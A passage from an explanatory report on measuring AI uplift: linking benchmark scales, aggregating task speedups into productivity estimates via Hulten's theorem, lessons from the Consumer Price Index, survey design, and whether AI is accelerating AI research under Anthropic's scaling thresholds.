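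The shared tasks connect the two scales. Say their average difficulty is 1 on the old scale, because they were among the harder old tasks, and −1 on the new scale, because they are among the easier new ones. The department must then add 2 to every figure on the new scale to convert it to the old one. This year's AI has an ability of 2.4 on the old scale, compared with 1.4 for last year's, and would have scored about 92% on the old set.

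The shared tasks should be ones that some systems solve and others don't. If every system solves a task, the results show that it is easy but not how easy. Each shared task gives its own estimate of the adjustment, so the department can also check for outliers. If most estimates are near 2 but one is 5, the answer to that task may have leaked. With 20 shared tasks whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the adjustment is about 0.4, which is small enough for the department to be confident that this year's AI is better.

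The department could also run last year's AI on the new tasks, if the developer still offers it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a related method to combine many benchmarks. Its scores have no natural unit such as hours, so they are harder to interpret, but the method doesn't require timing people on the tasks.

### What linking cannot repair

The simple model gives each AI a single ability. This works badly if AI improves quickly at one kind of task and slowly at another, as METR found with code and judgement. If all the shared tasks are coding tasks but half the new ones need judgement, the linked score will depend on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator happened to include. The evaluator should link and report the two kinds separately.

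Linking also doesn't change the definition of human time, which is still how long people take without AI. Suppose a bug takes an engineer eight hours to fix by hand, but now takes her one hour with a coding agent. It still counts as an eight-hour task. That is reasonable for comparing AI systems, but it doesn't show how much time the next system will save her, because she no longer spends eight hours on such bugs. METR (2026) notes that converting a time horizon into a speedup would require much richer data, such as screen recordings of people working with AI.

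Human completion times for new tasks may not be comparable with those for old ones. METR has already had trouble finding developers who will work without AI. If the people it times secretly use AI and finish twice as fast, an eight-hour task will enter the suite as a four-hour one. An AI that solves half of such tasks will then have a measured horizon of four hours instead of eight, although it is no less capable.

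The evaluator needs new samples of real work to cover work that the old suite never contained, such as supervising several agents. A link to the old suite cannot add that work either.

### Why old tests are worth keeping

Retiring every saturated test would be a mistake. An evaluator needs some old tasks to compare results across the old and new suites, and a test that is too easy for the best systems may still distinguish between cheaper ones. An office that sorts routine letters might use such a test to find a small model that scores as well as the most expensive one.

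Old tests can also show when a system gets worse. If every earlier version of an AI system solved 99 of 100 routine cases and the new version solves 90, the buyer should find out why before installing it. Only a long series of comparable scores can show a change in the pace of progress. For example, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores since that month.

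Old tests shouldn't go into the same average as new ones. Suppose a system stays at 95% on a saturated test and improves from 20% to 40% on a new one. The average rises by only 10 points, half the improvement on the test that can still measure progress.

### What a score report should state

Hua and colleagues recommend that a benchmark report identify the kind of work the benchmark represents, the setting of the test and the product the evaluators scored. The report can then state the strongest claim the score supports. Their example is SWE-bench, which gives an AI a description of a software problem and runs automatic checks on its solution. A high score supports the claim that the AI can write changes that pass those checks. It doesn't show that the AI can clarify what users want, review a colleague's code or plan a release.

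The date should be there too, and one date isn't enough. The tasks, the human times or deliverables and the AI system may come from three different years. For the memo test, a report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | Analysts wrote the briefs and model memos without AI in January 2025. The department tested the AI in November 2026. |
| Work | Writing a two-page policy memo |
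| Tested setting | The AI received a clear brief and ten relevant sources. It had one attempt and could not ask questions. |
| Product and standard | A finished memo that a senior analyst would send without changes |
| Result | 70 of 100 memos, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points |
| Strongest supported claim | Given a clear brief and the right sources, the AI writes a memo of the standard expected in January 2025 about 70% of the time. |
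| Not tested | Finding the sources, agreeing the question with the minister's office and revising the memo after comments |

A time horizon needs to be reported with the version of the suite, the success rate, the confidence interval and the share of long tasks for which the human time is only an estimate. Without the success rate, one person could correctly give Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours and another as just over one hour.

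## Adding task results up to a firm or an economy

A department may know that its AI system writes an acceptable memo 70% of the time without knowing how much more work the department will get done. A finance ministry has the same problem for a whole country. Both have to combine results for single tasks into one total, which most forecasters do using a rule from economics called Hulten's theorem.

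### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the theorem in 1978. It states that a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of costs. If checking documents makes up a fifth of an insurance company's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the company can settle about 2% more claims for the same money. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the reverse example for an economy, in which output falls by 2% when a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive.

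With many tasks, the gains add up:

ln(output after / output before) ≈ Σ share of costs × ln(cost before / cost after)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which for small changes is almost the same as the percentage change.

For a whole economy, the share is the cost of a task relative to national income. Workers receive about 60% of US income, so a task that accounts for 10% of all pay has a share of 6%. The sum is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Forecasters who want to predict growth in output per hour use the task's share of all pay instead, and assume that firms will invest more as AI makes them more productive.

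The theorem is reliable for small changes because people have already arranged their work sensibly. If moving ten minutes from one task to another would have helped much, they would have done it. So when a task gets slightly faster, nearly all the gain is the time saved on the amount they already do. How they rearrange the rest of their work hardly matters unless the change is large, when it matters a great deal. The table shows the rise in output when AI speeds up a task that takes 10% of working time. Cunningham calculated the fivefold figures.

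| How readily people switch tasks (elasticity of substitution) | Task 5% faster | Task five times faster | Share of time on the task after the fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 0.48% | 8.7% | 2% |
| Enough to keep time shares constant (1) | 0.49% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Readily (2) | 0.50% | 40% | 36% |

One can treat a fivefold speedup as a long series of small ones and apply the theorem to each. But the task's share of time may change along the way, while the formula holds it at 10%. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that this assumes people do 1% more of a task whenever it takes 1% less time. The theorem doesn't support that assumption for a particular job. For example, a lawyer who can draft contracts in a fifth of the time won't necessarily find five times as many clients.

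The theorem also assumes competitive markets, where the cost of a task matches what it is worth, and it describes the economy after everyone has adjusted. It leaves out how long the adjustment takes and what it costs.

### Two estimates, fifteen times apart

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the task framework, used this logic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from the Eloundou ratings, which put about 20% of US labour costs in tasks exposed to AI. A study of computer vision had found that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of exposed work, so he counted only 4.6% of labour costs as affected within ten years. He assumed a saving of 27% on those tasks, the average from two experiments with early assistants. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and by labour's share of income gave a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

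Tamkin and McCrory (2025), both at Anthropic, reached a far larger number in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each piece of work would have taken a professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. They then matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks, counted every task missing from the sample as no gain, and assumed that all US employers would adopt AI within ten years. On this basis, they estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year.

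METR simplifies the calculation to 11% of pay times ln 5, since a task that takes 80% less time is done five times as fast. This makes it easy to compare with Acemoglu's calculation.

| Input or result | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pay in affected tasks | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain on those tasks | 0.27 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 6.0 |
| Labour's share of income | 0.57 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
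| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 10.6% | 15 |

Most of the gap comes from the gain per task. If Tamkin and McCrory had used a saving of 27%, their estimate of the ten-year rise in labour productivity would have been 3.5% instead of almost 18%.

Neither figure is a good estimate of today's savings. The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% used systems from the early days of ChatGPT, and current ones can do much more. The 80% leaves out much of what people do after the chat ends, such as checking facts or rewriting a draft. In the most extreme case, Claude judged that users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes. If a teacher then spends an hour adapting the plan to her class, she saves less time than that estimate implies. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this problem, and note that randomised trials had found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss.

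Claude's time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But because the comparison covers only programming, it doesn't show whether an hour of curriculum planning in a chat resembles an hour of it in a school.

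The smaller difference, in the share of pay, arises mostly because Acemoglu removed the work that would be too expensive to automate. Before he did so, his share of pay was larger than Tamkin and McCrory's, at 20% against 11%. His 23% is also tied to a particular time, since it reflects which work was worth automating at one date's prices and for one kind of AI.

### Anthropic's revisions

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations from its chat app, Claude.ai, and a million requests that companies' software had sent to Claude through its API. Both samples again gave 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic then reduced the gain on each task to account for how often Claude failed, and varied how readily it assumed people in an occupation switch between tasks.

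| Assumptions | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (elasticity of 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, allowing for failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic's adjustment for failures, which multiplies the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate, is probably too small. Suppose Claude does a one-hour task in 12 minutes and succeeds two times in three, and the user notices each failure and does the work by hand. The task then takes an average of 12 + 60/3 = 32 minutes, a speedup of 1.9, whereas Anthropic's method implies 2.9. With these figures, the original 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7 instead of 1.2. Anthropic's defence is that people may use Claude only for the parts of a task where it works. Some surely do, but they have to know in advance which parts those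 are.

According to a footnote in the same report, the 1.8-point estimate includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Anthropic chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. If every task with at least 15 appearances counts, the estimate rises to roughly 5 points a year. The AI and its users are the same in both estimates, and the only difference is how many tasks on the O\*NET list are assigned a gain instead of zero.

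The weights are also uncertain, because Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how workers divide their time. It estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Such guesses can matter more than the number of tasks AI can do. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks listed for data entry workers, but one of those takes most of their time. For microbiologists, it covers half of the listed tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their day.

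### One fast hour in ten

METR's objection, that people shift within a category towards what Claude does fastest, would still apply after all of these revisions. To see how much it matters, suppose the policy analyst spends 10 of her 40 weekly hours on memos. Nine of those hours go on memos that depend on talking to colleagues and knowing what the minister will accept, and one goes on summaries of published documents, which AI makes five times faster. Only that one hour shrinks, to 12 minutes, so her old week takes 39.2 hours and the uplift is 40/39.2 = 1.02, or 2%. An evaluator who finds the fivefold speedup in her chat records and applies it to all ten hours will conclude that her old memos now take two hours and her old week 32, an uplift of 40/32 = 1.25, or 25%.

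Hulten's formula overstates the gain by a similar factor, giving 0.25 × ln 5 ≈ 0.40 instead of 0.025 × ln 5 ≈ 0.04. In general, if AI speeds up only a fraction c of the old hours in each category, the estimated gain should be multiplied by c. Tamkin and McCrory's ten-year gain of 18% would become 9% if c were a half, and less than 2% if c were a tenth. Neither they nor METR measured c, and METR's case rests on what seems plausible. Tamkin and McCrory list as a limitation that people are likely to bring Claude the instances it suits best.

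Suppose the analyst now changes her work. She still spends ten hours a week on memos, but because AI has made summaries so quick, she now spends five of those hours on them. Without AI, her new 40-hour week would take 35 + 5 × 5 = 60 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 50%. If she meets the conditions under which value lies between the two time measures, the true gain is between 2% and 50%, and the evaluator's 25% could be too high or too low. The gain is near 2% if hardly anyone reads the extra summaries, and could approach 50% if each is worth almost the time it would have taken to write by hand.

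This happens because the calculation combines old weights with new speedups. Old weights alone would make it an underestimate of the gain in value, since they ignore the extra summaries. The speedups come from work people chose because AI is good at it, which pushes the other way. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate contains several other errors of uncertain size:

| Choice in the calculation | Likely direction of the error |
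|---|---|
| Weights describe work before AI | Too low |
| Tasks missing from the sample count as no gain | Too low |
| AI stays as good as it was in autumn 2025 | Too low |
| Speedups come from requests people chose to bring | Too high |
| Much of the checking and repair after the chat is left out | Too high |
| Every employer adopts AI within ten years | Too high if adoption is slower |

An evaluator can measure c by having people use AI to redo a random sample of memos from before the department had it. Redoing twenty old memos would have shown that most of the analyst's work didn't get five times faster. The evaluator should also repeat the measurement, because the mix of requests changes quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that uses of Claude.ai had become more varied since its January report, that the average conversation involved slightly lower-paid work, and that experienced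 users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often.

### What the national figures show so far

If AI were already adding 1.8 points a year, one might expect to see it in official statistics. US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is 0.9 points above the average for the business cycle from 2007 to 2019, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%.

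The information sector looks more promising. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so this sector is a natural place to look first for gains. But it also includes software companies that sell AI, and their sales could raise the sector's output per hour even if nobody else worked faster. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an obvious incentive to impress them.

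In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four Federal Reserve economists, judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, whereas Tamkin and McCrory assume universal adoption. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. A factory that runs its machines for longer can produce more per worker even if no one has found a better way to do a task.

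The evidence on jobs is no clearer. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects as small and somewhat mixed. Hours worked rose by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter while output rose by 2.6%, which could mean that AI is replacing labour or that fewer people are looking for work. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits the prediction that automation lowers the share, but the decline began long before chatbots.

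None of this can show whether Acemoglu or Anthropic is right. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and the statistics are not nearly precise enough to detect that. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated growth over the past year at 2.1%, then revised it to 2.4% a few weeks later, a change more than twice the size of Acemoglu's effect. In March, the bureau had cut its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised its estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

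A gain of 1.8 points would be much easier to see, but Tamkin and McCrory didn't predict it by now. Their figure spreads the effect of full adoption over a decade, and the productivity J-curve is another reason to expect little gain at first. Statisticians may also miss part of any gain. If a law firm uses AI to write better contracts at the same price, measured output rises only if statisticians adjust the price index for quality. Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to record the transformation only after long lags.

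### The case for a rough sum

The alternatives available to a finance ministry also have flaws. National statistics arrive late, surveys of workers are unreliable, and an expert's hunch is also a sum over tasks, with weights nobody can see. A forecaster who uses Hulten's theorem at least has to write down her inputs. Because the inputs are written down, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show that Acemoglu and Anthropic disagree mainly about time savings, and Anthropic could revise its own estimate within three months. Tamkin and McCrory also call their figure an exercise based on current use, not a prediction.

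This argument justifies the method but does little to justify the single number it usually produces. Anthropic's own alternative estimates range from 0.6 to about 5 points a year, before allowing for substitution within categories. A ministry planning its tax revenue needs to know that range and which inputs produce it. Judging by the table of ratios, if a forecaster can improve only one input, the best choice is probably the time saving, measured on a random sample of old work.

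Unlike a ministry, a firm can check the sum against its own accounts while some of its offices still work without AI. Suppose the insurance company's task timings imply that AI should cut the hours per claim by 12%, but offices with AI use only 4% fewer hours per claim than offices without it. The company can then investigate whether the 8-percentage-point gap comes from the time staff spend checking, claims waiting for the next person, or kinds of document that nobody timed.

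## Deciding when to measure again

The insurance company's task timings will go out of date as its staff change how they settle claims, so it needs a rule for when to repeat them. American statisticians had the same problem with the Consumer Price Index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. For decades they replaced the basket only about every ten years.

### The price index and its ageing basket

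In the 1990s, the US Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission under the economist Michael Boskin to find out how inaccurate the index was. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

| Source of the error | Points a year |
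|---|---|
| People switch between categories, such as from steak to chicken | 0.15 |
| People switch within a category, such as from whole milk to low-fat | 0.25 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 |
| People switch to cheaper shops | 0.10 |

An error of 1.1 points a year grows to 14% in twelve years. The government used the index to raise pensions and adjust tax brackets, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an error of this size would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

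More than half of the error came from new products and better quality. The commission cites research which found that between 1983 and 1994 the price of heart-attack treatment rose 3.3% a year, while the cost of extending a patient's life fell 1.1% a year. Similarly, an evaluator who only times a lawyer's work misses improvements in the contracts.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics dealt with switching first. In 1999 it adopted a formula that allows for some switching within categories, and in 2002 it began publishing a chained index alongside the ordinary one. To calculate the chained index, statisticians compare each month's prices with the previous month's, weighting them by what people bought in both months, and multiply the monthly changes together. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*, the chained index rose about 0.2 percentage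 points a year less than the ordinary one between 2001 and 2023. That is close to the 0.15 points the commission had attributed to switching between categories.

The chained index's final figures come out 10 to 12 months late because the spending data take time to collect. Chaining also does little to correct for new products and changes in quality, which cause the largest part of the error.

### Linking several rounds of uplift

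An evaluator can chain measurements of AI uplift in the same way. The second example in METR (2026) is an engineer who divides her day equally between documents and pull requests. The value of her work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, and AI makes pull requests five times faster. A single comparison puts her uplift in value between 1.67, measured on her old tasks, and 3.00, measured on her new ones.

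Now imagine that AI improves in two equal proportional steps, each making pull requests √5 ≈ 2.236 times faster, and that the evaluator measures after each step. The engineer still divides her day equally, so for each step:

uplift on old tasks = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.236) = 1.382

uplift on new tasks = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.236 = 1.618

Here the old tasks are the ones she did in the previous round. The value of her work is multiplied by between 1.382 and 1.618 in each step, so over both steps it is multiplied by between 1.382² = 1.91 and 1.618² = 2.62.

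With four steps, each step makes pull requests 1.495 times faster. The two uplifts per step are 1.1985 and 1.2477, and raising each to the fourth power gives a range of 2.06 to 2.42. The true figure is √5, or about 2.24, because she ends up with as many documents as before and five times as many pull requests.

The range narrows because her mix of tasks changes less between rounds. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the gap. The last column of the table allows for measurement error, assuming a 10% margin of error in each round and independent errors across rounds.

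| Rounds after the first | Range for the uplift in value | Range allowing for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67–3.00 | 1.51–3.32 |
| 2 | 1.91–2.62 | 1.66–3.02 |
| 4 | 2.06–2.42 | 1.69–2.96 |
| 8 | 2.15–2.33 | 1.62–3.09 |

If a company's safety policy requires stricter safeguards once the uplift in value reaches 2, four rounds of exact measurements would show that it had reached that level. With a 10% error in each round, none of these schedules could show whether it had. Eight rounds would give a wider range than four, because the errors build up faster than the gap closes. The company should spend its money on making each round more accurate before it adds more rounds.

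Linking also makes it easier to find participants, because each round after the first compares the current AI system only with the previous one, as in METR's trial of Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.6. But the evaluator has to run each comparison while the older system is still available. Each link depends on the conditions that Cunningham and Whitfill set for the inequality, including that people choose the best mix for an unchanged objective.

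### Drift, new tasks and cost

Linked figures can drift from the truth even without measurement error. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* gives the example of two goods, with equal shares of spending, whose prices alternate between $1 and $2. Each period one price doubles and the other halves, so the simple average of the price ratios is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. A statistician who chained these averages would report 25% inflation every period, although neither good becomes more expensive in the long run.

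The same thing could happen if one AI update made coding twice as fast and writing twice as slow, and the next update reversed both. For someone who always spends half her time on each, the uplift from each update would be 1.25 on new tasks, compounding to 1.56 over the two, and 0.8 on old tasks, compounding to 0.64. Her true uplift over the two would be 1, because she would be back where she started. The geometric mean of the two measures is 1 for each update, so an evaluator should report it along with the range.

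Drift in the actual chained price index, which uses a similar average, was only about 0.11% a year between 1999 and 2017. An index that used only the earlier month's spending in each link drifted upwards much more. In both cases, updating the weights less often reduced the drift. An evaluator can test for drift by adding an imaginary final round with the same times and tasks as the first. Without drift, the links will multiply to 1.

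Linking can bring measured uplift closer to uplift in value for some new tasks. In the earlier example, an engineer's AI agent took 15 minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand but was worth only one hour of her time. Her uplift was about 6 on new tasks and 1.09 in value. If an earlier agent would have needed 1.6 hours of her time, she would not have built the dashboard then either. The latest link would count it as 1.6 hours of work instead of 40, so the linked uplift on new tasks would be (7.75 + 1.6)/8 = 1.17.

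But if the earlier agent could not build dashboards at all, the evaluator has no intermediate time and must instead use the engineer's guess at how long she would have been willing to spend.

Each round also costs money. METR (2026) paid developers $50 or $150 an hour in its two trials. At those rates, timing 200 two-hour tasks would cost $20,000 or $60,000 in pay alone. Surveys can cost less per person. Bick and colleagues pay a survey company $5.50 per completed response, or about $27,500 for a wave of 5,000 people.

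### Whether a renewed list settles down

Updating a task list may change the work it describes. If AI developers train their systems on the tasks with the largest weights, people will spend less time on those tasks, and the next list will have different weights. One might hope that the list would eventually match the work.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied a similar loop in machine learning. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank later refits its model to the new data, its decisions change again, and so do the data.

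Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Refitting repeats one step:

next θ = the settings with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

A stable point is a θ that this step leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and:

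ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the bowl-shaped loss function curves, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the data or the settings change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never settle.

With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. Suppose a task list gives memos a weight of θ, and people respond by spending a share 0.2 + 0.5θ of their time on memos. Here ε is 0.5. If the weight starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 in the next three lists and approaches 0.4.

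Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which refitting never settles. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so the refitted prediction keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Something similar could happen if a developer automated memos only when they made up at least half of the list. People would stop writing memos, the next list would leave them out, the developer would drop the feature, and people would have to write memos again. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that stable points may not exist when decisions depend on a threshold. Buying a software licence is a decision of this kind.

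The theorem applies to task lists only by analogy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that in the basic model, using the same predictor again always produces the same data. But workers learn from experience, and AI companies release new systems regardless of what is on an evaluator's list. Nobody has measured ε for a task list either.

A list that has stopped changing may still be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point don't contradict the model. A firm that lets staff use AI only for the tasks on its list will find that the list covers all of their AI use, even if they could use AI for much more.

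Still, the analogy suggests checking whether the weights move less each round. If they moved by 8 percentage points between the first two rounds, then by 4 and then by 2, the evaluator can reasonably wait longer before the next round, but not if they moved by 8 points every time. A major new AI system could start the movement again.

### A survey that researchers can repeat

Between full rounds, a survey can show whether the work has changed. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran a suitable survey from 10 to 19 July 2026. Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults from a panel that it recruits by sampling US addresses, and 1,106 of them were employed. The survey covered ten common tasks from O\*NET, such as analysing data and maintaining records. For each task, workers reported whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, whether it saved time and how much they edited its output. They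 also reported whether AI had taken over work that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of workers said they had delegated at least one task to AI. Among people who did each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

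Later waves can be compared with these figures. With about 1,100 people in each wave, a rise in the 20% figure to 24% would exceed the margin of error on the change, but a rise to 22% would not. Comparisons for a single task are less precise because fewer people do it. If 200 people in each wave do a task, a change in AI use of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

The survey doesn't show why some tasks took longer. Epoch AI suggests that working with AI may be slow, or that people may be doing more of the task or doing it better. A repeated survey should therefore include questions about value as well as speed, as METR's survey of technical workers did.

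A survey with a fixed list of ten tasks also can't detect work that isn't on the list. Bick and colleagues found that the shares of different tasks in November 2025 were nearly the same as in three other waves, with correlations of about 0.98. But their respondents chose from tasks that O\*NET already listed for their occupations, so this is weak evidence that the work itself stayed the same. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on a March survey with a more open question. Among employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27% said it had replaced some of their tasks and 21% said they had started doing new ones.

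Even small changes in wording can make survey waves hard to compare. In October 2026, Epoch AI began a monthly survey with a fixed core of questions. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that some of these questions differ from the March and July versions, for instance by asking about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". When a question has to change, researchers can give half of the respondents the old wording and half the new for one wave. They can then use the difference between the two groups' answers to link the old series to the new one, as shared tasks link an old benchmark to a new one.

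### A renewal procedure

The insurance company could test its AI system on 100 tasks. Forty would form a fixed core, which the company would repeat in every round with the same scoring so that it could compare AI systems over time. The other 60 would come from claims that staff have handled recently. In each round, the company would replace the 20 oldest of these with new ones, so each would stay for three rounds and most of the sample would carry over from one round to the next.

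The company should choose the new tasks in one month and time them in a later one. In 1978, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began rotating the items in its price sample. The rotation, combined with the bureau's formula, added about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured inflation, and nobody discovered the error for fifteen years. Part of the remedy was to wait between collecting the data for an item's weight and using its price in the index. The company needs a delay for a similar reason. If it picked claims from a week when the AI happened to do unusually well, the next round would probably look like a decline.

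Every three months, the company also asks staff at random moments what they are doing, and uses the answers to update the weights and the share of hours spent on work that isn't on the list. Timing tasks is more expensive, so it can wait until one of the thresholds below is crossed. These thresholds suit a company that can tolerate an error of about 10 percentage points.

| Trigger | Why it matters | What to do |
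|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of hours fit no task on the list | The exposure score could be wrong by up to 10 points | Add tasks based on what staff say they were doing |
| Staff refuse to do more than 10% of the work without AI, measured in unaided hours | If AI saves between 0 and 90% of the time on that work, the overall saving is uncertain by 9 points | Compare the AI with its previous version instead |
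| A task that takes half of working time becomes twice as fast relative to the rest | The uplift is already 1.33 on old tasks and 1.50 on new ones | Measure times and weights again and add a link |
| The AI passes more than 90% of the core tasks | The core may no longer separate good systems from better ones | Add harder tasks and keep some of the old ones |
| Managers redraw jobs or merge steps | The old step times may no longer add up to the time for a claim | Time complete claims again |

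If 12% of 400 random moments fit no task on the list, the true share could easily be below 10%, so the company should ask again before paying for a full round. It also needs to record both how many people refuse to work without AI and how many hours of work they refuse.

The company should write down the triggers before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who likes the current figure can keep postponing the next round. The company should also run a full round at least once a year, because the triggers could miss a change such as customers expecting faster replies. It can skip the yearly round if no plausible result would change its decision, for example because it is about to replace the AI system.

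When the company changes its method, it should recalculate the earlier figures too. In 1985, the Bureau of Labor Statistics improved its treatment of housing costs in the index used for Social Security pensions, but did not revise the figures for earlier years. The index stayed 4.7% higher than it would have been if the new method had been used throughout, which made pensions higher. Treasury economists estimated that by 1996 this had added $271 billion to the federal debt.

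## A full case: is AI speeding up AI research?

Some AI companies' safety commitments now depend on how the company measures uplift, much as American pensions depended on how statisticians measured prices. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more capable models, has included a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect a rate of improvement in its models' capabilities that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research work, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

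A company that underestimates the acceleration could pass such a threshold without noticing and keep precautions meant for slower progress. This mistake is easy to make because the threshold is about a whole company's progress, while most of the evidence is about individual people, lines of code or test tasks.

### What staff report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

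METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so a researcher who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Anthropic contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but contacting only the people with worrying answers can push the result in only one direction. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

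The question is also based on a fixed idea of an entry-level researcher's job. AI could run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the direction of research. It would not replace any individual researcher, but METR points out that progress could still speed up enormously.

Anthropic has also asked staff how much more productive AI makes them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median answer of 2 times for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean of 4 times for the later Claude Mythos Preview. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the average was about 12 times for the most capable internal model. These three figures are not a trend, because a few very high answers raise a mean but hardly move a median, and the 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji in the company's chat.

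It is also unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who considers how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI is estimating uplift on new tasks, and respondents in METR's survey put that uplift well above their gain in value.

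### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers really were twice as productive, Anthropic's progress would not double. Cotra explains this with a simple model in which capabilities improve because the company trains models with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.

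Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that methods improve in proportion to the square root of labour. If better methods also accounted for half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, then:

overall acceleration = ½ + ½ × √(labour uplift)

| Labour uplift | Acceleration in methods | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
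| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
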